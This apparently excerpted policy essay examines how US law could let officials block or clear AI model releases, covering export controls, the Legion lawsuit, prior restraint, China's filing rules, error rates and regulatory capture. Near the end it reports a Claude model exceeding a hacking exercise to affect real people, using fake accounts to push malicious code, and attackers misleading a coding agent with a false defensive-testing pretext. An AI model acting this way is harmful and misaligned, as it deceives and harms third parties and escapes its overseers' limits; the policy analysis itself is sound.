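Even if the government won all these arguments, it would not have a veto over releases to Americans, because export law controls what foreigners receive. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so a developer that could verify nationality might be able to keep serving American customers.

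Export law is weaker still when the developer publishes the weights. The regulations generally exclude software and information that a company makes available to everyone, and a developer would argue that this exclusion covers open weights. The government's authority would then be least certain over open-weight releases, which are the hardest to undo.

### The Legion lawsuit and the need for a statute

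Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company sued the government on 23 June 2026, eleven days after the shutdown, and asked a federal court in Washington to set aside the letter. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

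Legion argues that the letter went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The emergency powers act lets presidents restrict foreign transactions in an emergency, but Congress barred them from using it to control "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion's complaint puts Fable in that category.

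Commerce lifted the restriction a week after Legion sued, so the government could ask the judge to dismiss the case because there is no longer an order to set aside. Courts sometimes refuse such requests when officials could repeat the action, as Commerce could here. If the case ends without a ruling on whether the letter was legal, the next developer to receive a similar letter will know no more about its legality than Anthropic did.

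The suit also shows that a block can harm the developer's customers. A customer may lose its whole business over a product it didn't make and can't fix, while the developer has reasons to settle quietly with officials it will deal with again. A statute could let affected customers submit evidence and ask for time to change suppliers.

Few lawyers think the President could create a general licensing system for AI without Congress. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory system with no plausible basis in statute. The June executive order didn't cite one. The Supreme Court has also held, most notably in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes decisions of vast economic and political importance. That rule would probably apply to a veto over the AI industry's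 leading products.

Supporters of relying on existing law reply that danger may arrive before Congress acts. Export controls let officials respond in a day, and BIS can make them more orderly without new legislation. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary classification for models above stated technical limits, so that every developer would know what triggers a control. That would improve on private letters, but it would still cover only exports, and a court might decide that using a hosted model isn't an export.

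Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must write the framework if the federal government wants the power to allow or stop the use of AI models. Some in the industry agree. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

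A statute would also have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders forbidding speech before it occurs, are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't justified the restraint.

The closest precedent comes from the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rule gave officials almost unlimited discretion with no prompt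 review by a court. The full court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, so it is not binding. The government then relaxed its rules in January 2000. Later that year, however, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

Developers can argue that model weights are information too, and that researchers publish and study them. Users also have a right to receive information, and nearly all the answers a blocked model would have given are lawful. Banning the whole model to stop advice about malware would also suppress lawful answers, such as advice about tax returns.

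The government replies that people use weights to run a machine, not to learn ideas by reading billions of numbers, and that a rule about whether the machine can break into a power company has nothing to do with any opinions in its output. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate conduct that includes some speech if it has an important reason unrelated to the message and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. One trial judge's preliminary view gives the government only modest support.

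In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, accepting that some information is dangerous enough to justify a restraint. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. An AI developer would challenge a block on the same grounds if rival models could already do what officials feared.

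The Supreme Court's rules for film censorship suggest how to draft a stronger statute. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the First Amendment didn't protect it. An AI law could follow the same pattern by listing dangerous abilities, excluding political content from the review, and letting officials stop a release briefly while they ask a judge for more time. Such a law would have a reasonable chance in court when applied to hosted models whose hacking ability has been measured. Its chances would be worst for published weights, because publishing them looks most like publishing a book.

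### How China's filing rule became a veto

China has the best-known example of a filing requirement that works as a veto. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), by an analyst at a free-market think tank in Florida, traces how this happened. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022. In 2023 it required companies offering generative AI to the public to carry out a security assessment and register before launch. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values".

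Some of the aims match those of Western regulators, such as preventing crime, discrimination and leaks of personal data. The system also protects the Communist Party's control over political information. In a technical standard from February 2024, officials turned both aims into tests. Developers had to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of those tested. They also needed at least 500 questions that it should answer, including ones about China's political system and history, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those tested, so a model that avoided politics altogether could fail.

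By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 generative AI services. The veto hasn't prevented China from building a large AI industry. But that total includes only successful filings, so we can't tell from it how many companies gave up or changed their models to pass.

The 2023 rules apply to AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public there. They are designed to control what Chinese users read, so they are a poor template for preventing dangerous AI weights from spreading abroad.

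Loesel fears that an American review would move in the same direction. A government might begin by asking a developer to prove that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. American developers could challenge the second demand in court, a protection that Chinese companies lack, but they might still comply if a lawsuit meant missing a launch.

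In May 2026, he recommended that the government keep relying on voluntary testing. A month later, Commerce shut down a model that had gone through weeks of such testing. A government without a formal veto can still block a model under another law, and that law may have fewer limits than one written for the purpose. The Chinese example is a better argument for limiting what a reviewer may test, and for letting the developer launch if the reviewer doesn't answer, than for having no statute.

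### How often a block would be wrong

Dangerous models may be rare, and if they are, even a good test is unreliable as the sole reason for a block. The following figures are illustrative.

Suppose developers submit 40 models in a year and two are too dangerous to release. The test catches 80% of dangerous models, so on average it flags 1.6 of them and misses 0.4. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 38 harmless models, which adds 3.8 false alarms. Of the 5.4 models the test flags, only about 30% (1.6 ÷ 5.4) are dangerous.

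| | Wrongly flags 10% of harmless models | Wrongly flags 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Harmless models flagged | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 68% |

If better testing reduced the false alarm rate to 2%, about two-thirds of the models it flagged would be dangerous. The test would still miss one dangerous model every two and a half years on average.

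A flag that is right only 30% of the time may still justify a block. With the original figures, officials stop about 2.4 harmless models for each dangerous one, so blocking every flagged model is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model would do more than 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That is easy to believe of a two-week block on a model that could help cause an epidemic, but harder to believe of a permanent block on a model that finds ordinary software bugs, particularly if hospitals and banks would have used the model to fix those bugs.

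Officials won't know the real error rates at first. They could estimate the false alarm rate by testing models that have been in public use for a year without serious harm. It is harder to estimate how many dangerous models they miss, because a missed model may not cause visible damage until long after release.

### Temporary and permanent blocks

A temporary block gives officials time to find out whether a flag is right. Suppose a second team tests every flagged model, with the same error rates but errors independent of the first team's. On average, it would confirm 1.28 of the 1.6 dangerous models and only 0.38 of the 3.8 harmless ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But officials would also release another 0.32 dangerous models a year, raising the total missed from 0.4 to 0.72. They could reduce that number by holding a model whenever the two results differ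 and investigating why.

In practice, two teams using similar methods would make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The second team should use different questions and, if possible, work for a different agency.

Even a short block can do harm if it comes without warning. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 18 days in June, and argues that the government needs responses between inaction and a shutdown. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without notice or contractual remedy. An article in Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana then advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls, and argues that the lost trust will be hard to rebuild.

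Much of this damage came from withdrawing a product that people already relied on. If officials had held Fable 5 for 18 days before its launch, customers would have been annoyed but wouldn't have had to rebuild their software. A reviewer should therefore block mostly before release. After release, it should first consider narrower measures, such as disabling one ability or suspending access for one group of users. The European Commission's power to restrict a model could also allow such measures.

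Permanent blocks have a different weakness, because the reason for them can disappear. An ability that only one model has this year may be common in cheap models next year, and a developer may find a safeguard that works. Even presidential prohibitions can change. Dechert explains that President Biden's order against the sale of U.S. Steel left room for further presidential action. President Trump used it five months later to permit the sale on conditions. The reversal suggests that officials should write down from the start what would persuade them to lift a block, so that the decision depends on new evidence rather than a change of president.

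For a hosted model, a block could lapse after 30 days unless a more senior official renewed it on the basis of a second test. The order would state which ability caused concern and what test result would clear the model. For published weights, the block could continue until the developer showed that the danger had passed, with a compulsory review every six months. The developer would then bear the burden of proof only where a mistaken release could never be corrected.

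Developers can also block their own models. A company that discovers a serious fault in a model through its own tests may shelve it before any official sees it. Those tests may reveal faults that a government test of hacking ability would miss, such as a tendency to deceive users.

But the company remains free to change its mind, and financial pressure may lead it to. A statute could require developers to tell the reviewer when they shelve a model for safety reasons and whether their staff are still using it. The reviewer could then test for the same fault in the next version, and in models from other developers who may not have looked for it.

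## Protecting the review from industry capture and political favour

A developer with billions of dollars at stake in a release has good reason to lobby the officials reviewing it. So do rivals who would gain from a delay, and a president may want to reward or punish the company. Capture means conducting the review to serve any of them instead of its stated purpose. Officials can do this while following every legal procedure, which makes capture hard to detect from outside.

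### What would count as evidence

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may be worth a lot to a few companies and cost each member of the public very little, so the companies lobby much harder. Frontier AI fits this pattern because it has perhaps five to ten American firms, while the people a misused model might one day harm don't know they are at risk.

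A decision that pleases a company may still be correct. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) want proof of two things before calling a regulator captured: that it repeatedly departed from the public interest in the industry's favour, and that the industry's own efforts caused this. The evidence to look for depends on who benefits.

| Who benefits | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
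|---|---|---|
| The whole industry | Officials repeatedly clear releases against their testers' advice after developers lobby them | A new safeguard or better data changed their minds |
| Established developers | Newcomers wait longer or get harsher terms for models with similar test results | Officials already know the established developer's methods and can check its work faster |
| The politicians in charge | Results follow a developer's political standing, or conditions serve aims the law doesn't mention | A new president weighs the same risk differently |

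A regulator may review newcomers more slowly for innocent reasons. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Daniel Carpenter used drug approval to show that a regulator that learns from experience will tend to favour older firms even if nobody lobbies it.

A high approval rate does not prove any of these failures. Suppose exporters are considering 100 sales, 30 of them dangerous. They know the rules, so they don't apply for 25 of the dangerous ones. An honest office receives 75 applications, refuses the five dangerous ones and approves 93%. An office would also approve 93% if it approved those five as a favour and refused five harmless sales by companies without connections.

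### The argument over BIS's approval rate

In early 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released figures on export licences for Chinese companies on the Entity List. In the first quarter of 2022, BIS approved licences worth more than $23 billion and denied only 8% of applications (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). The South China Morning Post gives the counts as 192 approved, 19 denied and 31 returned without action. BIS approved 79% of all applications, or 91% of those it decided.

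McCaul followed with a review of the bureau that December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) lists its main charges: BIS approved virtually every licence for controlled technology going to China, routinely ignored the security agencies, and too often put business first. The charge of putting business first is plausible because BIS belongs to the department that promotes American exports.

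The review also found that nearly 98% of the listed items exported to China in 2020 were exported without a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*. An approval rate doesn't count those exports. An industry that wanted weaker controls might do better to lobby over which items need a licence than over individual applications.

In its *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already replied to the first set of figures. BIS said that it publishes its policy for each company on the list, so exporters mostly apply when they expect to succeed. It also said that most of the licences covered low-technology goods, that the totals didn't show the conditions attached to them, and that exporters never used a substantial number of licences in full.

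A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released data in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). From 2018 to 2023, BIS handled 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved 2,641, or 67%. The approved applications were worth about $335 billion, only 38% of the total value, and those it denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion. The approvals for Huawei included gym equipment and office furniture.

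The values are exporters' estimates of what they might ship, generally over four years, so they are a poor measure of actual trade. The biggest disagreement is over whether to count returned applications. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calculates that BIS approved about 93% of applications for China over five years if returned ones are excluded, and 73% if they are included.

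The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) examined 76 of 17,801 approvals for China and found none that broke the rules. In a simple random sample of that size, finding no violations would still be compatible with nearly 700 improper approvals among the 17,801. The auditors tested only whether officers followed the rules, so they would have missed capture if exporters had influenced the rules themselves.

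One rule let companies share advanced chip technology with Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence. The same audit took no position on the rule, but it criticised BIS for not reducing the risk that the technology would then reach China. BIS relied on the companies' internal controls but had no programme to check whether they worked. Industry liked the rule, but the Defense, State and Energy Departments had also cleared it, which weakens the case that companies had captured BIS.

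McCaul's charge that BIS ignored other agencies would be better evidence of capture than any approval rate if Congress could show how often BIS approved a sale over the Defense Department's written objection, and who had lobbied for the sale. AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* reports that he proposed letting the departments decide by majority vote instead of giving BIS the final say. BIS later granted hardly any Entity List licences for most of 2025, under a new president but the same statute, which exporters would presumably have prevented if they controlled the bureau.

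### Rivals who raise security concerns

American companies have used CFIUS against foreign competitors. In 2005 the Chinese state oil company CNOOC bid about $18.5 billion for the American oil company Unocal, outbidding Chevron. Chevron and its supporters in Congress attacked the bid. CNOOC withdrew before CFIUS reached a decision, and Chevron bought Unocal for less than CNOOC had offered.

In January 2018 the American chip designer Qualcomm privately asked CFIUS to examine a hostile takeover bid by Broadcom, then based in Singapore. President Trump blocked the bid in March. Qualcomm's managers had an interest in keeping their company independent, but CFIUS also had a security argument, because it feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and leave the Chinese company Huawei dominant in mobile networks.

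*The Political Economy of Inward FDI* (Tingley, Xu, Chilton and colleagues, 2015) examines Chinese attempts to buy American companies. Political opposition was more likely in industries sensitive for security, in economically distressed industries, and in those where China restricted American buyers. Security and economic interest therefore both played a part. But the study measured opposition rather than CFIUS's decisions, and CFIUS may have resisted some of that opposition.

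*Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dinc and Erel, 2013) found that European governments tended to prefer domestic buyers for large companies. It also found that they intervened more where far-right parties were strong, which is hard to explain by security alone. Nobody outside government can test CFIUS equally well, because its files are confidential.

An AI reviewer will also receive reports of flaws from a developer's rivals, and some will be correct. Amazon, whose researchers found the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, is a large investor in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Outsiders couldn't easily judge its motives, but these didn't matter if the flaw was serious. The reviewer should accept such reports, record who sent them and repeat the test itself before acting.

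### U.S. Steel and the golden share

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for about $14.9 billion, including debt. Cleveland-Cliffs, an American competitor, had bid earlier with the support of the United Steelworkers union, which opposed the sale to Nippon Steel. U.S. Steel has its headquarters in Pennsylvania, a closely contested state in the 2024 presidential election.

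Both leading presidential candidates took a position on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) finished reviewing it. Donald Trump promised in January 2024 to block the deal. President Biden said in March that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned, and the United Steelworkers union endorsed him six days later. That December, CFIUS told Biden that its members could not agree on whether Nippon's proposed commitments would remove the national security risk. Nippon had reportedly offered to let the government veto cuts in production capacity. Biden prohibited the deal on 3 January 2025.

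The official concern was that a foreign owner might reduce American steel production. The companies sued, arguing that Biden had decided for political reasons and turned the review into a formality. They also sued Cleveland-Cliffs and the union's president over an alleged campaign to stop the deal. Both denied wrongdoing.

Trump ordered a new review in April and approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in June, subject to a national security agreement. Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028 and gave the government a golden share, which Dechert describes as perpetual. U.S. Steel needs the government's consent to close certain plants, move production or jobs abroad, change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh. Its charter gives these rights to Trump by name while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

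The government used this influence within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, then reversed the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the stoppage.

A power over plant closures fits the stated fear of lost production, so the agreement wasn't simply a political prize, although a veto over the company's name has nothing to do with that fear. The early public promises are stronger evidence of political influence, because they gave both men a reason to want a particular result from the review. It's also difficult to see why a government veto over production was inadequate in January but acceptable in June, unless the other terms greatly reduced the risk.

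A president with a golden share in an AI developer could influence which models it released and perhaps the political content of their output. To prevent similar influence through the review, each release condition should name the tested danger it reduces. Officials who want jobs or investment from a developer should have to seek them under a different law.

### The payments for Nvidia's licences

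In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. After its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump, Nvidia said in July that officials had promised it licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. He said he had first asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated him down.

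Trump defended the sales by calling the H20 obsolete. Other officials argued that selling Chinese companies older American chips would keep them dependent on American technology. That is a real argument for granting a licence, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury should receive 15% of the price. The payment did not reduce any danger the chip posed, and if the chip posed none, the government had no security reason to hold up the sale.

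The payment was also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. McCaul's committee had recommended changing the Act so that BIS could charge fees to fund enforcement. That August, Nvidia told investors the government had not published a regulation requiring the 15%. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, so the arrangement raised little money.

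In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. In January BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exporters that meet security, testing and production criteria (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026). The same week, Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for testing before going to China, so the government could collect its share as an import duty.

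The tariff reduced the legal problem but left the conflict of interest, because a government that earns money from each sale loses revenue when it refuses a licence. BIS's annual report for fiscal 2025 lists the April restriction on the H20 among the bureau's achievements without mentioning the payment that followed. The public record doesn't show whether officials completed a security assessment before Trump and Huang settled on a price.

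In a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that BIS had given G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced chips without a licence. She noted that Emirati officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency ventures. BIS says the Emirates is a key military ally and that its technology agreement has strong security conditions. The investments create a conflict of interest, but their timing alone can't prove that anyone traded chips for them.

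### The testing centre and the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026). Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information about a plan to move three senior officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months before to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer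 to decisions about AI.

The centre was already unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute has since also served as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

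Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers.

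No one has shown that the White House changed a test result, so the new arrangement alone isn't evidence of capture. It could even have helped in June, when Commerce shut down Fable 5 although, by Anthropic's account, the department's own testers had rated the safeguards highly. But unless results are published, outsiders have little chance of noticing if one is changed.

The choice of "trusted partners", who get a model before the public, raises a similar concern. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the June executive order limits them on paper, because developers help choose the partners and early access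 is meant to protect critical infrastructure. Early access for a party committee would be hard to justify on those grounds, but the framework that applies the order is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether the limits hold.

Anthropic has more reason than most developers to worry about favouritism. The Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. A California court ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld another made under a different law (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Neither ruling concerned the June export controls, but a developer in such a dispute can't easily tell a security decision from a punishment.

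### Separating testers from deciders

Congress removed the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that the board could criticise the department's own regulators. It publishes its findings but can't order anyone to act on them. An AI testing centre could work the same way, with its own budget and a director serving a fixed term.

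A fixed term may not protect the director much, because the Supreme Court has been widening the President's power to fire officials. A rule that testers must sign and date their findings before sending them to the deciding official, who could disagree in writing but not edit them, would be harder to get around. The official would also have to read the findings before acting, which would address the White House's complaint about coordination.

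Separating testers from the officials who decide on a release matters most when those officials can block it. An official who wants to stop a release for political reasons needs a finding of danger to justify the block, and testers who work for that official may feel pressure to supply one.

### Published reasons and conflict rules

For each decision, the reviewer could publish a page giving the kind of ability tested, the result in broad terms, any conditions and the danger each condition addresses. The page could leave out test questions and trade secrets. It should also list meetings and calls about the case with the developer, its competitors, members of Congress and the White House.

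Publishing the reasons for a decision helps most when clearance is conditional. A developer that has accepted an improper condition will usually keep quiet about it, because it wants to launch and will need the same officials' approval again. Officials would have struggled, for example, to explain in writing how asking Nvidia for 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China reduced any security risk.

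Federal law already makes it a crime for most executive branch employees to work on a matter in which they have a financial interest, but the ban doesn't cover the President or Vice President. Congress could reduce that gap by requiring a Senate-confirmed official to sign each decision and the President to give written reasons for overruling one, though these measures would expose conflicts more often than prevent them.

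Testers need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than most officials because many will come from AI companies and may still own shares in them. They should sell those shares, stay out of cases involving a recent employer, and wait a year before joining a company whose model they tested. The law should also forbid the reviewer to take payments, equity or gifts in return for a decision. Anthropic's promise to provide computing power for government research is useful, but Congress should pay for anything the testers depend on. These rules matter most when the reviewer is deciding whether to block a model, because blocking one could add billions of dollars to a competitor's value.

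### Audits and reports to Congress

A developer will complain about a wrongful block, but nobody has the same reason to challenge a clearance that was too generous. Audits are therefore most valuable for clearances, including conditional ones. An inspector general can work inside the department and see cases quickly, but the President can remove inspectors general, and Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025. GAO works for Congress, so it is more independent of the President, but it has often had trouble getting information from intelligence agencies. Since the NSA decides which models are covered under the June order, an AI statute should give GAO explicit access to the classified tests.

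With about 40 reviews a year, auditors could examine every case rather than a sample. They should check whether officials followed the rules and whether each decision matched the testers' findings. The audit of China licences did not include the second check.

Congress strengthened reporting on export licences in August 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer: Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) explains that BIS must report to two committees each year on who applied to export to certain listed companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries, what they wanted to sell, its value and whether BIS approved. These reports are exempt from public disclosure. A trade lawyer quoted in the article expects closer scrutiny and slower processing, and warns that leaks could damage companies' reputations.

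The law gives Congress no information it couldn't already request, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. It does require BIS to report without waiting for a committee chairman to ask, which matters when the chairman belongs to the President's party. But someone has to enforce that requirement. In July 2026 Warren was still asking BIS for the annual report for 2024 that another law required.

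Reports to Congress matter most under a notification system, which produces no formal decisions and so leaves little else to examine. The reviewer's reports should list every filing and every request to delay a launch, including informal ones. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override restrictions on a model. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the President may veto. An override would therefore usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

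### Equal treatment of rivals

A developer can lose its lead over another through a delay of a few weeks. Equal treatment therefore matters most under a licensing rule, where officials can hold back a release just by answering slowly. The reviewer should give every developer the same published tests and deadlines, handle filings in the order they arrive, and explain any exception. Companies inside and outside the frontier group should see new rules at the same time.

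Publishing each developer's average wait would help, but small differences could easily be due to chance. If ten developers each submitted four models a year, and review times typically varied by ten days either side of the average, one developer's average would have to differ from the others' by more than about ten days before chance became an unlikely explanation. Auditors would learn more by finding pairs of models with similar test scores that officials treated differently, and asking why.

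### Pay that keeps technical staff

Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government must rebuild its AI expertise. An office without experts has to rely on developers to explain their own models, which gives the industry influence without any lobbying. Staff who expect to earn several times as much at an AI company may also avoid offending a future employer.

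This matters most for conditional clearance, because officials must negotiate technical terms with a company's engineers and then monitor them for months. Most federal career salaries are capped just below $200,000. Congress has let financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more, and it could do the same for these officials. Multi-year funding would also help. BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual budget (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says*, 2025).

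CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each of the 36 testers in the earlier staffing example cost $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, the centre would have $1 million left for everything else, including computers, lawyers and managers. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. Funding from Congress, or from a fixed levy on all large developers, would be safer than fees that depend on how many releases the centre approves.

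## Checking where AI models differ from investments and exports

CFIUS reviews a purchase that closes once, and BIS licenses a specified item for a specified buyer. A hosted AI model keeps changing after its release, and almost anyone with an internet connection can use it. Before a legislature borrows methods from CFIUS or BIS, it should check whether those methods depend on features that AI models lack.

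### Clearances that go out of date

The main fact CFIUS examines before clearing a deal is that a particular foreigner will own a particular business, and this usually stays true for years. A clearance for an AI model is accurate only until the developer changes the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates Claude Fable 5.1 to about 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later.

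A clearance can also become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. Someone may find a way around its safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, or customers may connect it to new tools. Caputo points out that the EU AI Act regulates "models", although the systems and agents people build from them may become a bigger source of risk.

Unconditional clearance suits AI models least, because someone may find a new way to misuse a model a week after it is cleared. Many companies file voluntarily with CFIUS to get the safe harbour, but a government can't sensibly offer the same protection for a model. It could promise not to reopen the review of a tested version unless new evidence appeared, such as a serious jailbreak. That would protect developers less than a CFIUS clearance does, so fewer would file voluntarily, and the government would probably have to make filing compulsory.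 Notification works better for a product that changes, because a developer can send a short notice for each important change.

### Undoing a mistake

A government can get a hosted model switched off much faster than it can unwind a purchase, as the Fable 5 and Jupiter Systems cases showed. It can therefore still limit the damage after launch, which is an argument for requiring only notice. But any attack code the model has already written can still be used after the model is switched off.

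Nobody can recall published weights, so officials need the power to block publication or set a condition that the developer must meet first. A smuggled chip is less of a problem because it provides only one chip's computing power, whereas people can copy published weights many times.

A developer can release a model in two steps, and a reviewer can intervene between them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps on 24 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot said it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). No outsider could check the company's figures at the launch. A government could require a longer gap than Moonshot's 11 days and have its own testers examine the version the developer intends to publish.

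Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the security case for restricting model weights unsubstantiated, because attackers can extract training data and even model parameters by querying a hosted model. That is a good reason not to treat hosting as safe. But a developer can notice and limit suspicious queries, and the attacker may get only an imperfect copy. Someone who downloads published weights gets the whole model at once, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

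### Dangerous users and dangerous models

CFIUS starts a threat analysis with the foreign buyer, and BIS checks the customer and the destination. The user's identity matters for hosted models too. Woodward and Rogoyski recount an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Anthropic's coding agent that they were doing defensive security testing, then left an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work to it. They tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Experience in screening foreign buyers would help a reviewer write conditions on who may use such a model.

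Those conditions don't help if a model is dangerous no matter who has it. If a model gives workable instructions for making a pathogen, an American user could cause an epidemic as easily as a foreign one. Neither investment review nor export control normally decides whether Americans may sell a product to other Americans. For this kind of danger, a reviewer needs to set conditions on the model's abilities and safeguards, or have the power to block it.

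Misalignment has no counterpart in the older review systems. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not want. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

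Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then ran simulated versions of the exercise (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

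A foreign buyer can sign a mitigation agreement because it controls its own conduct, but a developer can't make the same promise on behalf of a misaligned model. Conditions for clearance would have to limit what the model can reach, for instance by cutting it off from outside networks or requiring a person to approve risky actions. If officials can't find limits that work, they need the power to block deployment.

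### Tests that the model may recognise

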